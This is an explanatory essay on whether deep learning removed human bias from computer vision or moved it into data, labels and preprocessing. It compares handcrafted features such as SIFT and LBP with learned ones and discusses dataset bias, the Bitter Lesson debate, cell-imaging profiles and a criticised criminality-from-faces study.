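# Did deep learning remove human bias from computer vision or move it elsewhere?

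## Handcrafted features, learned features and the meanings of bias

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or whether two portraits show the same person. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image), and a vision system must turn those numbers into an answer. For decades, engineers did much of this work by hand. They chose which image properties to measure, wrote formulas for them, and left only the last step, from measurements to answer, to a learning procedure. After 2012, most of the field switched to deep learning, in which training also determines the measurements, by adjusting millions of numbers until the system gives the right answers on example images.

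Handcrafted formulas reflected their designers' opinions of what matters in an image, and many people expected those opinions to disappear when learned features replaced the formulas. Some researchers hold that they did. Others reply that human preconceptions moved into the photographs people collect, the labels they attach and the processing in between. Still others argue that bias could never have been removed, because no learning system can work without built-in assumptions. People on different sides often mean different things by "bias", and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how each kind of system works and where people make choices in it.

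### Features that engineers wrote

Raw pixels are a poor basis for classifying images. The simplest trained classifier, a linear one, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a threshold. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, explained that this fails on pixels because two photographs of Samoyed dogs in different poses and places can differ almost everywhere, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can look nearly identical. The classifier therefore needs measurements of the image that change little with pose or lighting but still differ between dog and wolf. Before 2012 these were usually handcrafted features, meaning measurements whose formulas a person wrote.

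One of the best-known handcrafted features is SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes it in full. The program first finds distinctive points in the image at many sizes; a picture of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 of them. Around each point, it takes a patch of 16 by 16 samples and computes the gradient at every sample, which is the direction in which brightness rises fastest and the steepness of that rise. It then divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid, sorts the gradients in each square into eight bins by direction, and adds up the gradients in each bin. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per point. To recognise an object, the program compares these numbers with those of stored points from known objects and keeps groups of at least three matches that agree on the object's position, size and orientation.

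Lowe designed the program to discount changes in lighting. A gradient is a difference between pixels, so adding the same amount to every pixel changes nothing. Multiplying every pixel by a constant multiplies all 128 numbers by that constant, and the program cancels this by scaling the list to a fixed length. Scaling does not cancel the effect of bright areas reaching the highest value a camera can record, which changes some gradients much more than others. To reduce this effect, Lowe capped each number at 0.2 and rescaled the list.

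Lowe chose the value 0.2 through trials on photographs of the same objects under different lights, and he also settled the 4 by 4 grid and the eight directions by experiment. The tolerance for small shifts in position came from a model of neurons in the visual cortex. Lowe cites earlier experiments with computer models of objects, in which allowing gradients to shift raised recognition of objects rotated by 20 degrees from 35% to 94%. Designers of handcrafted features therefore drew on geometry, theories of vision and test images, not only on opinion, but they still interpreted the results and set the constants themselves.

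*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) applied a related idea, HOG, to finding people in photographs. HOG covers a whole region of the image with a grid of gradient histograms instead of describing scattered points. The researchers varied each stage of the computation and concluded that fine-scale gradients, a fine division of directions, a fairly coarse grid and careful normalisation of local contrast all mattered. The method separated people from background almost perfectly on MIT's existing collection of pedestrian photographs, so the researchers assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated images.

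Local binary patterns (LBP) are simple enough to compute by hand. *Gray Scale and Rotation Invariant Texture Classification with Local Binary Patterns* (Ojala, Pietikäinen and Mäenpää, 2000) describes a version that compares a pixel with eight neighbours arranged in a circle. A neighbour at least as bright as the centre gives a 1, and a darker one gives a 0. If the centre pixel is 50 and its neighbours are, in order, 60, 55, 40, 30, 45, 52, 70 and 50, the code is 11000111.

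| Version of the patch | Centre | Neighbours | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 60, 55, 40, 30, 45, 52, 70, 50 | 11000111 |
| 20 added to every pixel | 70 | 80, 75, 60, 50, 65, 72, 90, 70 | 11000111 |
| Every pixel rounded down to a multiple of 40 | 40 | 40, 40, 40, 0, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 11101111 |

Adding 20 to every pixel doesn't change the code, because the comparisons give the same results. Ojala and colleagues designed the formula this way because, they wrote, overall luminance "does not provide useful information for texture analysis". This is a clear example of a designer's assumption, a belief about what matters in images that a person builds into a system.

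The last row of the table shows a second, less obvious assumption. Rounding down to multiples of 40 very crudely imitates a dark or badly exposed photograph in which few distinct brightness levels survive. Two neighbours that had been darker than the centre, 40 and 45, now tie with it, and a tie counts as a 1. The code is stable only while the order of the brightness values stays the same, so using the rule assumes that the image is exposed well enough to preserve that order. The nine pixels are invented to illustrate the rule and are not evidence of how often it fails on real photographs.

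A smaller disturbance can also change the code. The eighth neighbour equals the centre exactly, so its bit would flip if camera noise lowered its value from 50 to 49. In *Median Robust Extended Local Binary Pattern for Texture Classification* (2016), Liu, Lao and colleagues, including Pietikäinen, described LBP as very sensitive to image noise and unable to capture larger structures.

For a general circle of P neighbours, Ojala, Pietikäinen and Mäenpää, in *Multiresolution Gray Scale and Rotation Invariant Texture Classification with Local Binary Patterns*, wrote the rule as

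LBP = Σ s(gₚ − g꜀) · 2ᵖ, with p running from 0 to P − 1,

where g꜀ is the brightness of the centre, gₚ that of a neighbour, and s is 1 for zero or a positive number and 0 for a negative one. With the first neighbour as p = 0, the original patch gives 1 + 2 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 227. The program computes such a code at every pixel and counts how often each pattern occurs. A simple classifier then assigns the image to the known texture whose counts fit best. The formula throws away contrast, the size of the brightness differences, by definition. The designers knew this, and proposed a separate measure of contrast for cases where the lighting was stable enough to trust it.

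Researchers improved such features by redesigning them. In one of their texture tests, Ojala and colleagues had an error rate of 39.2% with an early version that gave every rotated form of a pattern the same label. They then gave a single label to all patterns with more than two changes between 0 and 1 around the circle, arguing that rotation disturbs those most, and the error fell to 25.5%. Using sixteen neighbours instead of eight reduced it to 8.0%.

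### Features that training sets

A convolutional network, the type of deep learning system that displaced these methods, also computes measurements from small patches of an image. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights. For a 3 by 3 filter, the network multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by nine weights and adds up the products, then replaces a negative sum with zero. It repeats this across the whole image with the same weights. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives a large value wherever a dark area meets a brighter one to its right. Engineers wrote many filters like this by hand, but in a convolutional network the weights start at arbitrary values and training changes them.

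Training needs a collection of images that people have already labelled. The network processes an image and produces a score for each category. An error measure, which a person has chosen, gives the distance between these scores and the correct label. The procedure then works out, for every weight in the network, how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient of the error with respect to the weight, and the update is

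new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the procedure lowers the weight by 0.02. It adjusts all the weights at once, using gradients averaged over a small batch of images, and repeats with further batches until the error stops falling. Backpropagation makes the calculation practical by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, backwards from the output, so that the error at the output also determines how the filters in the first layers change.

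Networks stack many such layers. LeCun and colleagues write that filters in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular angles, those in the second layer to arrangements of edges, and those in later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. They say the key aspect of deep learning is that "these layers of features are not ...". A learned feature is a measurement whose formula was set by training on example images. Engineers can discard the network's final scoring step and keep the rest as an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other tasks.

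*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network that persuaded the field to adopt deep learning. The version republished in 2017 reports training 60 million weights on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the correct category for 17.0% of the test images, considerably better than earlier methods. In the 2012 round of the ImageNet competition, the field's main contest, deep learning almost halved the error rate. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, that computer vision researchers then "rapidly abandoned previous hand-engineered approaches". Many later systems use a different network design, the transformer, and some learn without human labels, but training still sets their weights by reducing an error.

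The shift to learned features changed what determines the response to brightness. Adding 20 to every pixel raises a filter's sum by 20 times the total of its weights. If the weights add up to zero, as in the edge filter above, the sum stays the same; otherwise, the filter responds to overall brightness. The designers of LBP decided in advance how it would handle brightness. In a network, the response depends largely on the training images. If brightness helps to predict the label, lowering the error favours weights that pick it up, but if brightness varies at random, training tends to make the scores insensitive to it.

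People still design a good deal of the network. LeCun and colleagues list four ideas behind convolutional networks: local connections, shared weights, pooling (merging neighbouring responses so that small shifts matter less) and many layers. They justify shared weights by assuming that a pattern which can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere in it. Like the assumption about luminance, this one comes from the designer, but it is much more general and doesn't specify which patterns the network will detect.

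### Where people decide

Features are one stage of a longer process. Smits and Wevers (2022), in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, examined the papers behind six widely used image collections and found roughly the same five steps in all of them: choosing a task, choosing categories, collecting images, labelling them and evaluating the results. A working system also needs features, a classifier and preprocessing, which covers everything done to an image between the camera sensor and the model. The table compares the two kinds of system.

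| Stage | Handcrafted system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Task and categories | People decide | People decide |
| Collection | People choose sources and search terms | People choose sources and search terms, usually for far more images |
| Labelling | People assign labels or choose a program to do it | People assign labels or choose a program to do it; some systems skip this stage |
| Preprocessing | People set sizes, crops and corrections | People set sizes and crops, and often alter training images on purpose |
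| Features | People write the formula and tune its constants | Training sets the weights; people choose the network's design and the error measure |
| Classifier | People choose the type; training usually sets its weights | Training sets its weights together with the features |
| Evaluation | People choose the test images and the score | People choose the test images and the score |

The two systems differ most in the row for features. With deep learning, people no longer write the formulas, but they still make most of the other decisions. This does not show how much bias was removed with the formulas, since one row may have mattered more than all the others together. Learning the features also changes how the rows depend on each other. A lopsided collection of photographs could distort the classifier and perhaps a few constants in the handcrafted system, but not the formula, whereas in the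 learned system it also shapes the features.

The stages were never independent. Smits and Wevers report that the makers of Caltech 256, an image collection from 2007, began with 304 categories and dropped 48 because they could not download enough good images. The supply of images online therefore partly determined what a vision system would learn to recognise.

Preprocessing can hide human decisions in the same way, even in a system that isn't trained on images. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, tested an LBP face matcher that learned nothing from example faces. People had still chosen each step that came before the matcher computed its codes. Commercial software located the eyes, and each photograph was then rotated, scaled, cropped to 128 by 128 pixels and filtered to even out the lighting.

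### Five things people call bias

A designer's assumption is not necessarily unfair or wrong. Ignoring overall brightness makes sense for telling brick from bark under changing light, but not for telling day from night. When people say that deep learning removed human bias from computer vision, they often mean that it removed such assumptions from the features.

Inductive bias, a broader and more technical idea, is whatever makes a learner arrive at one generalisation rather than others that fit its training data equally well. Suppose a training set holds only red mugs and blue plates. "Red things are mugs" and "things with handles are mugs" both fit it, so the images don't determine what a system should call a red plate. Something else has to, such as the design of the network or the way training adjusts the weights. Part of this bias reflects a designer's assumptions, but nobody chose the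 rest with mugs or any other object in mind. On the third view of the dispute, every learner needs some inductive bias.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a collection of images and the visual world it is supposed to represent. It can arise from which images people select, how they photograph and label things, and which images they use to represent everything outside a category. A system trained on a biased collection may do well on test images from the same source and badly on images from other sources.

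The remaining two senses of bias concern people in the pictures. A demographic gap is a difference in a system's error rate between groups, for instance when a face matcher fails more often on women than on men. A stereotyped association is a link between a group and an activity, object or trait that affects the system's output, as when a model tends to label a person holding a saucepan as a woman. A model might be wrong equally often about men and women, and so have no demographic gap, while its mistakes about each still follow the stereotype.

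A system can have less bias in one sense and more in another. Suppose a team wants to tell cats from dogs, and its photographs happen to show the cats in dim rooms and the dogs in sunshine. A classifier that uses LBP codes cannot use the difference in brightness, because the LBP formula discards it, though the classifier could still go wrong by relying on the different textures of carpet and grass. A convolutional network has no such rule, so it may well learn to use brightness to recognise dogs, in which case it will do worse on dogs indoors. The network's features contain fewer of the designer's assumptions, but dataset bias has more influence on its answers. Neither system has a demographic gap, since the pictures contain no people.

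Face matchers can be less accurate for some demographic groups even without training on faces. Klare and colleagues tested six matchers on 102,942 police photographs from Pinellas County, Florida. Three were commercial products, one could be retrained by the researchers, and two used handcrafted features, LBP in one case, with no training on faces. All six were least accurate on women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30. Because the untrained matchers could not have learned this from an unbalanced training set, the researchers concluded that these groups are inherently harder to recognise, and suggested make-up as a possible reason for women.

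The first half of that reasoning is sound, but the conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The untrained matchers still relied on their designers' assumptions about which measurements describe a face, and every photograph had passed through the same eye-finding software and lighting filter. All the photographs came from one sheriff's office. A formula poorly suited to some faces, or a booking-room camera that recorded them in less detail, could have produced the same pattern of errors.

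Training data also affected accuracy. Klare and colleagues trained their own matcher, which started from the same LBP codes, on separate demographic groups. It recognised Black subjects about 5% better when trained only on Black subjects than when trained only on White or only on Hispanic subjects. Training it only on women brought no comparable gain for women. A measured gap between groups can therefore come from the formula, the photographs, the training set or a mixture of these, and error rates alone are not enough to identify the cause.

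## The case that learned features remove human bias

People who credit deep learning with removing human bias may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that learned features contain fewer human assumptions than handcrafted ones. A stronger claim is that people now have less influence on the whole system, including its data and labels. The strongest is that the results are fairer to the people in the pictures. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a weaker one can be true while a stronger one is false.

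### Why researchers wanted to stop designing features

The argument predates the breakthrough of 2012. The main message of *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), was that better systems come from "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics". They explained that in the usual system of the time, handcrafted features held most of the prior knowledge about the task, while the classifier was often general purpose. Accuracy therefore depended largely on whether the designer could think of good features, and designers had to start again with every new problem. Their convolutional networks, which learned features directly from pixels, read handwritten digits better than every other method they compared.

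A designer can write a formula only for a pattern that somebody has noticed and can describe. Edges are easy to describe, but useful combinations of them are not. LeCun (2008) wrote in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, "We can't build the second layer features by hand!" If each square of a 4 by 4 grid contains an edge in one of eight directions, there are 8¹⁶ arrangements, or about 281 trillion, which is too many for anyone to search for the ones that distinguish a dog from a wolf.

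Learned features can capture any pattern that helps predict the labels, even one no engineer has thought of. For example, LBP discards contrast, but a network trained on the same textures can use it wherever it lowers the error. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues wrote that designing good features by hand takes considerable engineering skill and knowledge of the subject, and that learning them avoids all of this, which they called "the key advantage of deep learning".

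Large image collections add to the advantage. A designer who looked at one image per second for eight hours a day could see all 1.2 million of Krizhevsky and colleagues' training images in about six weeks, but could not revise millions of numbers in the formula after every few images, as training does. LeCun and colleagues expected further successes because a method that needs little hand engineering can easily take advantage of more data and computing power.

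This is a good argument that learned features will contain patterns their designers missed, but a weaker one that those patterns will be the right ones. The network learns whatever lowers its error on the training images, including accidents of how people collected them, such as the dim rooms in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton acknowledge a related problem in *Deep Learning for AI*. They call it unrealistic to assume, as theorists usually do, that test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and they say that even the best systems tend to do worse when they move "from the lab to the field".

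The early advocates also accepted that a network needs some assumptions. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues wrote that every learning method needs at least a little built-in knowledge of its task, which they supplied through the network's design. They claimed that this approach replaces many specific assumptions about digits or dogs with a few general ones about images.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), extended the argument to the whole history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, and that the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses much more computation for search and learning. Building in knowledge is satisfying and helps in the short term, he writes, but progress then levels off.

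Sutton's examples come from several fields. In 1997, a computer using massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Computer Go followed a similar course 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers had looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (tube-like shapes used to model parts of objects) or SIFT features. Sutton wrote that "today all this is discarded" and that modern networks perform much better using only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

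Sutton ends the essay with a more ambitious goal than better features. He wanted AI systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Eleven years earlier, in the slides *EndtoEnd Learning*, LeCun (2008) had asked how much prior structure an intelligent system needs and answered, "The more intelligent, the less prior structure." Both statements come close to claiming that human influence should shrink overall, but they cover only what people build into the learner, not what they put into its training data.

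Sutton's evidence suggests that building researchers' ideas about chess, speech or vision into systems eventually held back their performance. That is a serious point against handcrafted features, but a more accurate system isn't necessarily a less biased one, and in vision several things changed at once. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton name the efficient use of several graphics processors and the effort by Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators to collect more than a million labelled images as two keys to the 2012 ImageNet victory. The best-known success of learned features thus depended on a huge amount of human labelling. In a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected more broadly that much of the human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the system.

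### Learning without the labeller

Self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without human labels, is the natural answer to the objection about labelling. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues predicted that learning without labels would become far more important in the long run, reasoning that people and animals learn mostly by watching what is around them, "not by being told the name of every object".

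Labels also carry little information compared with images. A label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out in *Deep Learning for AI*. For the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, that limit is just under 10 bits per image. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits, and although much of this is redundant, it still contains far more information than the label. A network can learn from the image itself by predicting hidden or corrupted parts from the rest.

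Labels also limit what a network learns, because training favors only information that helps predict them. *Cell-DINO* (Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues, 2025) studied this with microscope images of human cells. Earlier researchers had trained networks on labels giving a protein's location inside the cell. This encourages a network to ignore other differences, including those between cell lines, which are laboratory populations that each descend from one source.

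Cell-DINO trains its encoder without labels. It trains two networks, a teacher and a student, on random crops of the same image. The teacher receives only large crops, the student receives both large and small ones, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The resulting features worked well for both locating proteins and identifying cell lines. When only 1% of the annotations were available for a difficult collection of single-cell images, a classifier using these features did 70% better at locating proteins than a network trained with labels from the start.

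This supports the claim that learned features reduce human influence, since one set of features served two purposes and nobody had chosen it for either. But by matching the outputs for different crops, the researchers still assumed that a fragment of a picture should get much the same description as a larger view. For the single-cell images, they also used other programs, tuned to each collection, to find the individual cells.

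### "Unbiased" profiles of cells

Microscopy is one of the few fields where researchers regularly call learned features "unbiased". Much of the work uses Cell Painting, a method for finding out what drugs and genes do. Researchers treat cells with a drug or alter a gene, stain several parts of the cells with fluorescent dyes, and photograph them. Software turns the photographs into long lists of numbers called profiles. Drugs that produce similar profiles may work in similar ways. CellProfiler, a widely used program, builds profiles from handcrafted measurements of size, shape, texture and brightness.

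The word "unbiased" has two meanings in this field. *Semisupervised Contrastive Learning for Bioactivity Prediction Using Cell Painting Image Data* uses it for a broad readout of a drug's effects, rather than a test for one target chosen in advance. Handcrafted profiles can also be unbiased in this sense. The review *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (Serrano, Peters and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the whole method as producing "thousands of unbiased measurements".

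In the same review, Serrano and colleagues also write that learned features usually perform better than handcrafted ones, presumably because they capture "nuanced and unbiased descriptors that manual features may miss". Another possible reason they give is that researchers can train networks to reduce the effects of technical differences between experiments. Moutakanni and colleagues similarly introduce machine learning as a way to overcome the "biases and limitations" of conventional image analysis.

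Comparisons of learned and handcrafted features have given mixed results. If designers' assumptions had been hiding a great deal of biology, learned features should win by a wide margin on most tasks. In one comparison that Serrano and colleagues report, a learned system placed the correct mechanism of a drug among its ten best guesses 61.3% of the time, against 24.5% for CellProfiler's handcrafted features. In another, the learned features scored 0.42 and CellProfiler's 0.41. Simple counts of cells or mitochondria beat convolutional networks at predicting the outcomes of some laboratory tests. *Cell Painting for cytotoxicity and mode-of-action analysis in primary human hepatocytes*, a study of liver cells, found very similar performance from learned and handcrafted features.

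Learned features can also miss things that a handcrafted formula measures directly. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) reports that the outputs of learned encoders predict CellProfiler's measurements of brightness and texture well, but its measurements of shape poorly. The cause is unknown. It could be the design of the networks, the training images, or a training task that doesn't reward learning shape. If it is the task, whoever chose the task would have partly decided what the features measure, as the designer of a handcrafted formula does.

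Learned features also pick up laboratory conditions. Cells photographed on different days or plates can look different because of the reagents, the handling or the microscope, differences that biologists call batch effects. Moutakanni and colleagues used Cell-DINO features to predict how drugs work, with and without a correction for batch effects. Leaving out the correction lowered the score by 28%. Scores for three other learned encoders fell by between 19% and 36%, and the researchers found no evidence that Cell-DINO was inherently less prone to batch effects than other approaches.

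Correcting for these effects reintroduces human judgement, because somebody has to decide which differences are a nuisance. Moutakanni and colleagues made that decision explicitly in another analysis. They gave a correction program the cell-line labels and had it remove the differences between cell lines, which revealed groups of cells with proteins in similar places. The same step would have removed the differences that a biologist comparing cell lines wanted to study.

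### Who claimed that the results would be fairer

Neither the 2015 review nor *The Bitter Lesson* makes any claim about fairness between groups of people. Wu and Zhang did make one in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), which tried to tell convicted criminals from other people by their faces. They wrote that, unlike a human judge, a computer vision algorithm has "no biases whatsoever" due to past experience, race, religion, gender or age. The Intercept, in *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016), restated this as the argument that computers can't be racist because they are computers, which is harsher than the original wording but close to it.

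Wu and Zhang, who were not leading figures in deep learning, described all four of the classifiers they tested as free of human bias. One was a convolutional network, and the other three were simpler classifiers that used handcrafted features such as local binary patterns (LBP) and the positions of facial landmarks, so their claim did not depend on learned features. The network correctly classified 89.51% of 1,856 photographs of Chinese men as criminal or non-criminal. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time, because 1,126 of the men were in that group.

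Wu and Zhang collected the non-criminals' pictures from the internet, while the 730 pictures of criminals came from the police, including 330 from published notices of wanted suspects. They cropped every photograph to the face, converted it to grey and evened out the brightness, but a network could still have learned to tell the two sources apart. As a check, they assigned the labels at random and found that accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that the faces of criminals and non-criminals were intrinsically separable. The test cannot show this, because random labels break the connection with the source of the photographs as well as with crime.

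Critics focused on the data. Calling Bullshit's *Case Study*, part of a website about misleading uses of data, replied that an algorithm can only be as unbiased as its training data. Bowyer, King and colleagues argued in *The “Criminality from Face” Illusion* that attempts to detect criminality from faces are bound to fail and that the promising results are an illusion.

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (May 2017), Wu and Zhang agreed that they should have warned readers about possible biases in the data, and called it a serious oversight to have treated court convictions as the truth. They also disclosed that the criminals' portraits were government issued, whereas organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the non-criminals' portraits for their websites. They had been unable to control for social and economic status, and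 expected their classifiers to do worse with such controls.

Wu and Zhang kept a conditional version of the claim, writing that if the labels are free of human bias, nobody can deny that automated inference is more objective than human judgement. Even this is too strong for their own experiment, because the network could have learned to distinguish portraits made for company websites from those made for government documents, even if every conviction had been correct.

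## The case that human bias moved into data, labels and preprocessing

Five years before Wu and Zhang's paper, Torralba and Efros (2011) showed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that a program readily learns to tell which collection a photograph came from, even when the collections were meant to represent the visual world. The paper appeared a year before deep learning took over, and people who think human bias moved rather than disappeared still rely on its vocabulary.

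### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros picked three telltale images from each of 12 well-known collections and asked people to match the images to the collections. Most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right. The researchers then trained a program to do the same task, using 1,000 random images from each collection. The program used either 32 by 32 pixel thumbnails or handcrafted features such as HOG and gist, a summary of a scene's layout. On new images, the best version named the right collection 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training images.

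Some of the difference between collections is harmless, because one team wanted city streets and another wanted single objects. To reduce the effect of such goals, Torralba and Efros cropped images from five collections to show only the cars, then repeated the test. The program still identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech 101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked part of the cars in LabelMe.

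A recognisable collection is a problem only if it makes a vision system less accurate. Torralba and Efros checked this by training systems on one collection and testing them on another that shares its categories. They scored each system by average precision, which reaches 100 when every image with a car ranks above every image without one. Across six collections, car classifiers averaged 53.4 on images from their own collection and 27.5 on images from the others.

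The losses varied widely. A HOG car detector trained on Caltech 101 fell from 100 to 22.2, while one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 62.1 to 59.4. A person detector trained on PASCAL VOC did slightly better on the other collections than on its own, probably because some of them were easier. The size of a drop therefore reflects the difficulty of the test images as well as bias.

Torralba and Efros also calculated how much a training image from one collection is worth when a system is tested on another. If a system needs n training images from the test collection to reach some score, or n/α from another collection to reach the same score, each outside image is worth α images from the test collection. For cars, a LabelMe image was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC image on the PASCAL VOC test. They estimated that a modest improvement would take 12,500 PASCAL VOC car examples, ten times the 1,250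 the collection had. Using LabelMe images instead would take 12,500 / 0.26, or about 48,000.

### Four kinds of dataset bias

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes of dataset bias. One, selection bias, comes from which images get into a collection, as with ImageNet's racing cars. Keyword searches contribute to it because a search engine returns only particular types of image.

Capture bias comes from how people take pictures. Photographers usually put the object in the middle. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* also counts the camera as a source of capture bias. According to *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark for testing the effects of capture conditions, only a few earlier studies had looked at camera settings.

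Label bias arises because categories are often vague. If one labeller writes "grass" and another writes "lawn" for the same thing, a system trained on the first labeller's labels could be marked wrong against the second's, even when its answer is correct.

Negative-set bias is bias in the images that represent everything outside a category. Boats nearly always appear on water, so a program can find boats by looking for water unless its "not boat" images include plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. Torralba and Efros tested for this bias by keeping each collection's own car images but pooling the "not car" images from all six collections. Scores fell by 16% to 20% for detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC, but did not fall for those trained on ImageNet, which already had very varied negatives.

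In *A survey on bias in visual datasets* (2021), Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues extended the scheme to pictures of people. They widened capture bias into "framing bias", which includes the message a picture conveys. One of their examples is Heuer and colleagues' analysis of photographs accompanying American online news stories about obesity. The photographs cut off the heads of 59% of the obese people, but only 6% of the people who were not overweight.

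Correcting these biases takes further human decisions. Torralba and Efros suggested correcting the mug bias by flipping training images left to right. This is a form of augmentation, which means altering training images so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. Whoever flips the images has decided that left and right don't matter, which is reasonable for mugs but, as Torralba and Efros pointed out, not for writing.

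### Brooks's reply to Sutton

In *A Better Lesson* (2019), Rodney Brooks responded to Sutton's remark about convolution by pointing out that convolution is itself a human design. Because of it, the network does not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture.

Brooks's main example was colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different lights. Some pieces of tape on a stop sign had led one network to read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that people don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. An engineer could build a colour constancy stage into the system, or people could collect and label enough images for the network to learn it. Brooks considered the second option just as much a way of building in knowledge, and called it "sleight of hand" to claim otherwise. People also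 choose the network's design, plan its training and make special chips to run it. Brooks concluded that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity at every stage.

In a later essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks conceded part of Sutton's case. He wrote that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical to the success of image labelling, which meant dropping hand-built stages for lines, shapes, shading and colour constancy. But he maintained that people still specify the "ends" in end-to-end learning, which are the inputs and the desired outputs. For example, a camera sends its pixels as a stream of numbers, and engineers arrange them in a grid before any learning starts.

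Brooks makes a convincing case that the work moved, but work is not the same as bias. An engineer who writes a colour constancy stage commits the system to a theory of how light and surfaces interact. Someone who labels a picture "stop sign" needs no such theory, and the network may recognise the sign by its shape or lettering rather than its colour. Labelling can bring in other preconceptions, such as which signs are worth naming, but we can't tell how many from the hours people spend on it.

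### Human choices in six image collections

Smits and Wevers found human choices at all five steps in making Caltech 101, Caltech 256, PASCAL VOC, ImageNet, MS COCO and Open Images.

| Step | Examples of what people decided |
|---|---|
| Task | To treat understanding an image as naming, locating or outlining separate objects in it |
| Categories | Caltech 101's makers flipped through a dictionary; MS COCO's asked children aged 4 to 8 what they saw around them, then voted on the candidates |
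| Collection | Caltech 256's makers used two image search engines; PASCAL VOC's, MS COCO's and Open Images' used the photo-sharing site Flickr |
| Labelling | Students labelled PASCAL VOC at an "annotation party"; about 50,000 online workers helped to build ImageNet |
| Evaluation | ImageNet's makers averaged accuracy over all categories and compared programs with two people |

Collections built from Flickr over-represent one period of photography as well as one group of photographers. Three of the six collections, for example, have a category for the iPod. Flickr's users were uploading 4.3 million images a day in 2010, but over the next ten years much of that traffic went to Instagram and Snapchat. Smits and Wevers thought almost everyone had overlooked the resulting bias toward one period.

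PASCAL VOC's makers chose Flickr to reduce bias. They called the result a "very unbiased dataset" because vision researchers had neither taken nor selected the photographs. That description was too strong, but Torralba and Efros's tests suggest it was partly right, since detectors trained on PASCAL VOC performed almost as well on other collections. A human choice can make a collection more representative in one respect, such as the angles from which cars are shown, and less so in another, such as when the pictures were taken.

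People spent about 70,000 hours labelling 2.5 million objects in MS COCO, or roughly 100 seconds each, and its makers discarded the work of anyone they rated a "bad" worker. For Open Images, Google started with labels from a program trained on another Google collection, which a program had also labelled. Early human choices can therefore reach a new collection through a model, without anyone making them again.

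The choice of score affects what people notice. The program that won the 2014 ImageNet competition had an overall accuracy of 94.6%, but its accuracy was 100% for some categories, such as red foxes, and 59% for water bottles. People who look only at the average can miss a weakness like this, even when every label is correct.

### Is there a neutral way to collect images?

Better methods could fix some of these problems, for instance by drawing on several websites or recruiting more than two people for comparison. Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI* (2019), argue that no method could fix them all. They see political choices in a training set's overall scheme of categories, in its individual categories, and in its labeled images.

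Their clearest example is JAFFE, a 1998 collection of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions. Sorting the photographs by emotion presupposes that a photograph can show emotion, and using these categories presupposes six basic emotions and a neutral state. Labeling a picture "angry" presupposes that it shows anger, although the women were only acting. Adding thousands more faces would not necessarily change any of these assumptions.

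Crawford and Paglen conclude that training data has no "neutral," "natural," or "apolitical" vantage point. Pictures don't come with their own descriptions, so somebody has to decide what they mean. For the same reason, they deny that deleting offensive terms or balancing the skin tones in a collection would be an easy fix.

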